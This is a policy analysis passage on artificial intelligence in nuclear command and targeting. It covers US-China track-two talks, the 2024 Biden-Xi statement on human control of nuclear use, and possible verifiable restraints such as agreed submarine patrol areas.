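American presidents have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally having it recommend a course of action. Each change looks reasonable on its own, so it is hard to say where to stop. The federation worries about this "function creep" and wants a new review before a support tool is used for a more sensitive task.

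If a missile failed, AI that redesigned the attack could quickly assign a spare to its target. Lieber and Press counted fast reassignment among the improvements that make silos more vulnerable. Long thinks using AI to redesign attacks might also let a country deploy fewer weapons, but he ranks it among the riskier uses of AI because it gives software so much freedom during a nuclear war.

Long ranks risk mainly from the owner's point of view. He suggests, for instance, that warning systems could take in intelligence on a rival's readiness and patrol patterns. An American officer could then tell more easily whether a movement was routine, but the same intelligence would help locate the rival's weapons. A Chinese or Russian expert would probably rank monitoring and planning as much more dangerous than he does.

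He also offers a political explanation for Perimetr, which is better than the explanation that the Soviet arsenal was insecure. The Soviet Union had no clear rules of succession and little trust between civilian leaders and the military, so it built a semi-automatic system instead of delegating launch authority in advance. A leader today who trusted neither a successor nor the generals might want software that imitated his own decisions.

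### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held track-two talks on AI and national security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, has led the American team in recent years. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, has taken part from the beginning. The teams meet in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the talks.

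Several participants described the method in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). For the first few years they published nothing. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail, which Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought especially useful. A country that believes its rival is ignoring these failures has a reason to cut corners too, and the memos made that belief harder to hold. The teams also played through invented crises, some involving AI and nuclear use. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote them so that the accident in each could have happened to either country. Later the Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

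The main joint product is a glossary that compares the two governments' definitions without trying to merge them. Its first six terms include "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Xiao was encouraged that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

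The talks have also produced a short list of shared understandings, which the organizers published in April 2024 in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Under these understandings, weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. None concerns tracking launchers or submarines.

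Members of the Chinese team do worry about the tracking of nuclear forces. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian writes that better reconnaissance and strike systems could let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. He calls this "both a possibility and a temptation", and says the weaker side might have to use its weapons or lose them. He proposes a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, rather than a limit on surveillance. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes a similar worry outside the AI talks. China once protected its arsenal by keeping its size secret, but turned to mobile missiles and submarines as American detection improved. The United States has since become better at detecting Chinese submarines in the South China Sea.

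The two teams may have discussed tracking privately. It would be hard to address in an agreed text because the United States could lose a military advantage, whereas human control over launch doesn't require either government to give up anything it wants. Even the Chinese participants are cautious. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and recommends building on existing principles before attempting detailed military talks.

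Russian experts attended SIPRI's workshops but do not take part in this dialogue. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) covers all five recognized nuclear powers, including Russia. It is a study by a single author, with funding from the US State Department's arms control bureau, and it examines command rather than locating nuclear weapons. China has also had unofficial talks with Europeans. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes four meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025.

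### The statement of November 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement.

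In 2023, both governments were hesitant about committing to human control of nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes China's response that year as negative, or at least very cautious. The United States included human control in its February declaration on military AI but removed it from the November version. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, but Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" because each side had expected a different agenda.

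The track-two experts had announced their understanding on human control seven months before the leaders did, and Kahl said they were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. The timing is weak evidence that the talks helped. The United States had already promised human control in 2022, in a working paper with Britain and France that Horowitz (2026) cites, so the experts did not need to persuade the US government, and any influence they had was probably on the Chinese government.

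Jiang (2026) writes that American and Chinese experts warned about cyberattacks that could affect nuclear command, but that the two countries' policies did not reflect the warning. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant in the talks, says that participants in track-two talks can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability makes it safer to suggest an idea, but much harder to show later where a policy came from.

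The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who personally ordered a disarming strike against launchers that AI had found would comply with it. The 2022 promise was broader because it also covered actions critical to informing that decision, but an officer checking the software's list of targets might be enough to satisfy it.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, calls human control necessary but insufficient. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he writes that there are no agreed definitions and that nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to apply the principle. Meanwhile, their use of AI is growing. The association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral"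 to his command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The 2024 statement does not restrict that work.

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. Hass expected it to focus on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Edelman mentioned terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Both governments fear such attacks by outsiders, which makes them easier to discuss than one government's search for the other's missiles.

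### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, started a project in 2026 to identify agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that could attract support in both capitals. Its opening paper expresses doubt that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document. But concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, and the paper suggests that agreements involving both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on other AI or nuclear matters.

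The paper argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly, and that this matters more than how quickly the technology changes, which is a common reason for doubting that any agreement could last. The argument is good for weapons and command systems but weaker for the software that analyzes satellite images, because an intelligence agency can update it in secret.

The paper also argues that some standards for testing the technology are already public because private companies developed much of it, so an agreement could refer to those standards without exposing secret programs. Shared standards could help two governments agree on what counts as reliable software, but they would not reveal whether the software was searching for launchers.

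In another paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains why nuclear material is easier to monitor than AI. Inspectors can account for enriched uranium and plutonium because physics largely determines how much of either is significant for a weapon. Defining an equivalent amount of computing power for dangerous AI is much harder, since data and training methods also matter.

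### Restraints that would protect hidden forces

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposes ways for the United States and China to decide which dangers to address first. She notes that there is no accepted method for estimating the probability of a crisis caused by military AI. Governments could instead count the ways a crisis might start, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied to her in the same publication.

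Kahl offers eight proposals, including notice of military exercises that use AI and an exchange of testing principles. None would limit the tracking of launchers or submarines. The closest is a promise by each country not to use AI against the other's nuclear command system. He says stricter limits would be hard to check because the same software can run in civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Letting a rival inspect these systems would expose weaknesses and secrets.

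This table compares some possible restraints by what a rival could observe. The distance rule (from the RAND study) and the command pledge come from the assessments; the others are added for comparison.

| Restraint | Forces it would protect | How a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep strike weapons away from launchers | Mobile launchers | Satellites and radar | Very fast missiles, stealthy aircraft and submarines |
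| Keep attack submarines out of agreed areas | Missile submarines | Undersea sensors | A complaint reveals what the sensors can hear |
| Limit the number of radar satellites | Mobile launchers | Counting satellites in orbit | Better software gets more from each satellite |
| Do not use AI against nuclear command | Warning systems and launch orders | Searching one's own networks | The victim may not know whether the attacker used AI |
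| Do not use software to recognize launchers | Mobile launchers | No practical method | A secret violation costs almost nothing |

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Agreed areas for these submarines would address that danger, and they deserve more attention than they get in recent work on AI.

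A country could probably catch a navy that routinely broke such an agreement, even though attack submarines are hard to find too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country's sensors have a 20% chance of detecting each submarine that enters the area. After ten intrusions, the country would have an 89% chance of having detected at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a navy that entered only once, as a war began, would have an 80% chance of escaping notice.

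But late cheating would not help the attacker much. By Stefanick's figures for a protected Russian or Chinese patrol area, ten hunters starting with no knowledge of a particular missile submarine's location would have less than a 2% chance of finding it on the first day. A hunter that has followed the submarine since it left port is a greater danger, and an agreement could make such trailing much riskier in peacetime. The agreement would also have to cover drones and seabed sensors, or a navy could keep its submarines out of the area and use those devices to listen.

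The United States would need a good reason to sign. Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol compact areas near home, while American ones use large parts of two oceans, and no rival would agree to leave areas that big. The United States also wants access to the South China Sea for reasons unrelated to missile submarines. It might accept smaller areas in exchange for limits on China's growing arsenal, but China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise in a crisis.

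A country can also verify how many weapons a rival has without learning where they would be hidden in wartime. Under START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, mobile launchers stayed in small, declared areas for most of peacetime, where the other side could count them by satellite, but they could disperse in an emergency. An agreement on AI could preserve this arrangement by keeping strike weapons far enough away for the launchers to leave in time, but it could not stop either side from studying the roads the launchers would use.

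Kahl's pledge on nuclear command would be clearer if it covered all interference, with or without AI. Even then, a country that found an intruder in its network might not know whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. The pledge would still give each government a reason to keep its own hackers out of those networks, since discovery would be embarrassing as well as dangerous. Kimball would also require armed forces to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The reports and audits could improve safety within a country, but a rival would have little reason to trust the auditors unless it chose some of them, and no nuclear state is likely to allow that.

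Crisis communication is easier to agree on because neither side has to give up a weapon or a sensor. Qi proposes a channel for the United States and China to quickly share when an AI failure happened, what it affected, whether it might be a deception, and what each side was doing to contain it. Kahl wants agreed ways to verify voices and texts, so that a fake message could not pass as an official one. These measures could keep a stray surveillance drone from being mistaken for the start of a disarming strike. But a government preparing a real strike could use the same channel to lie.
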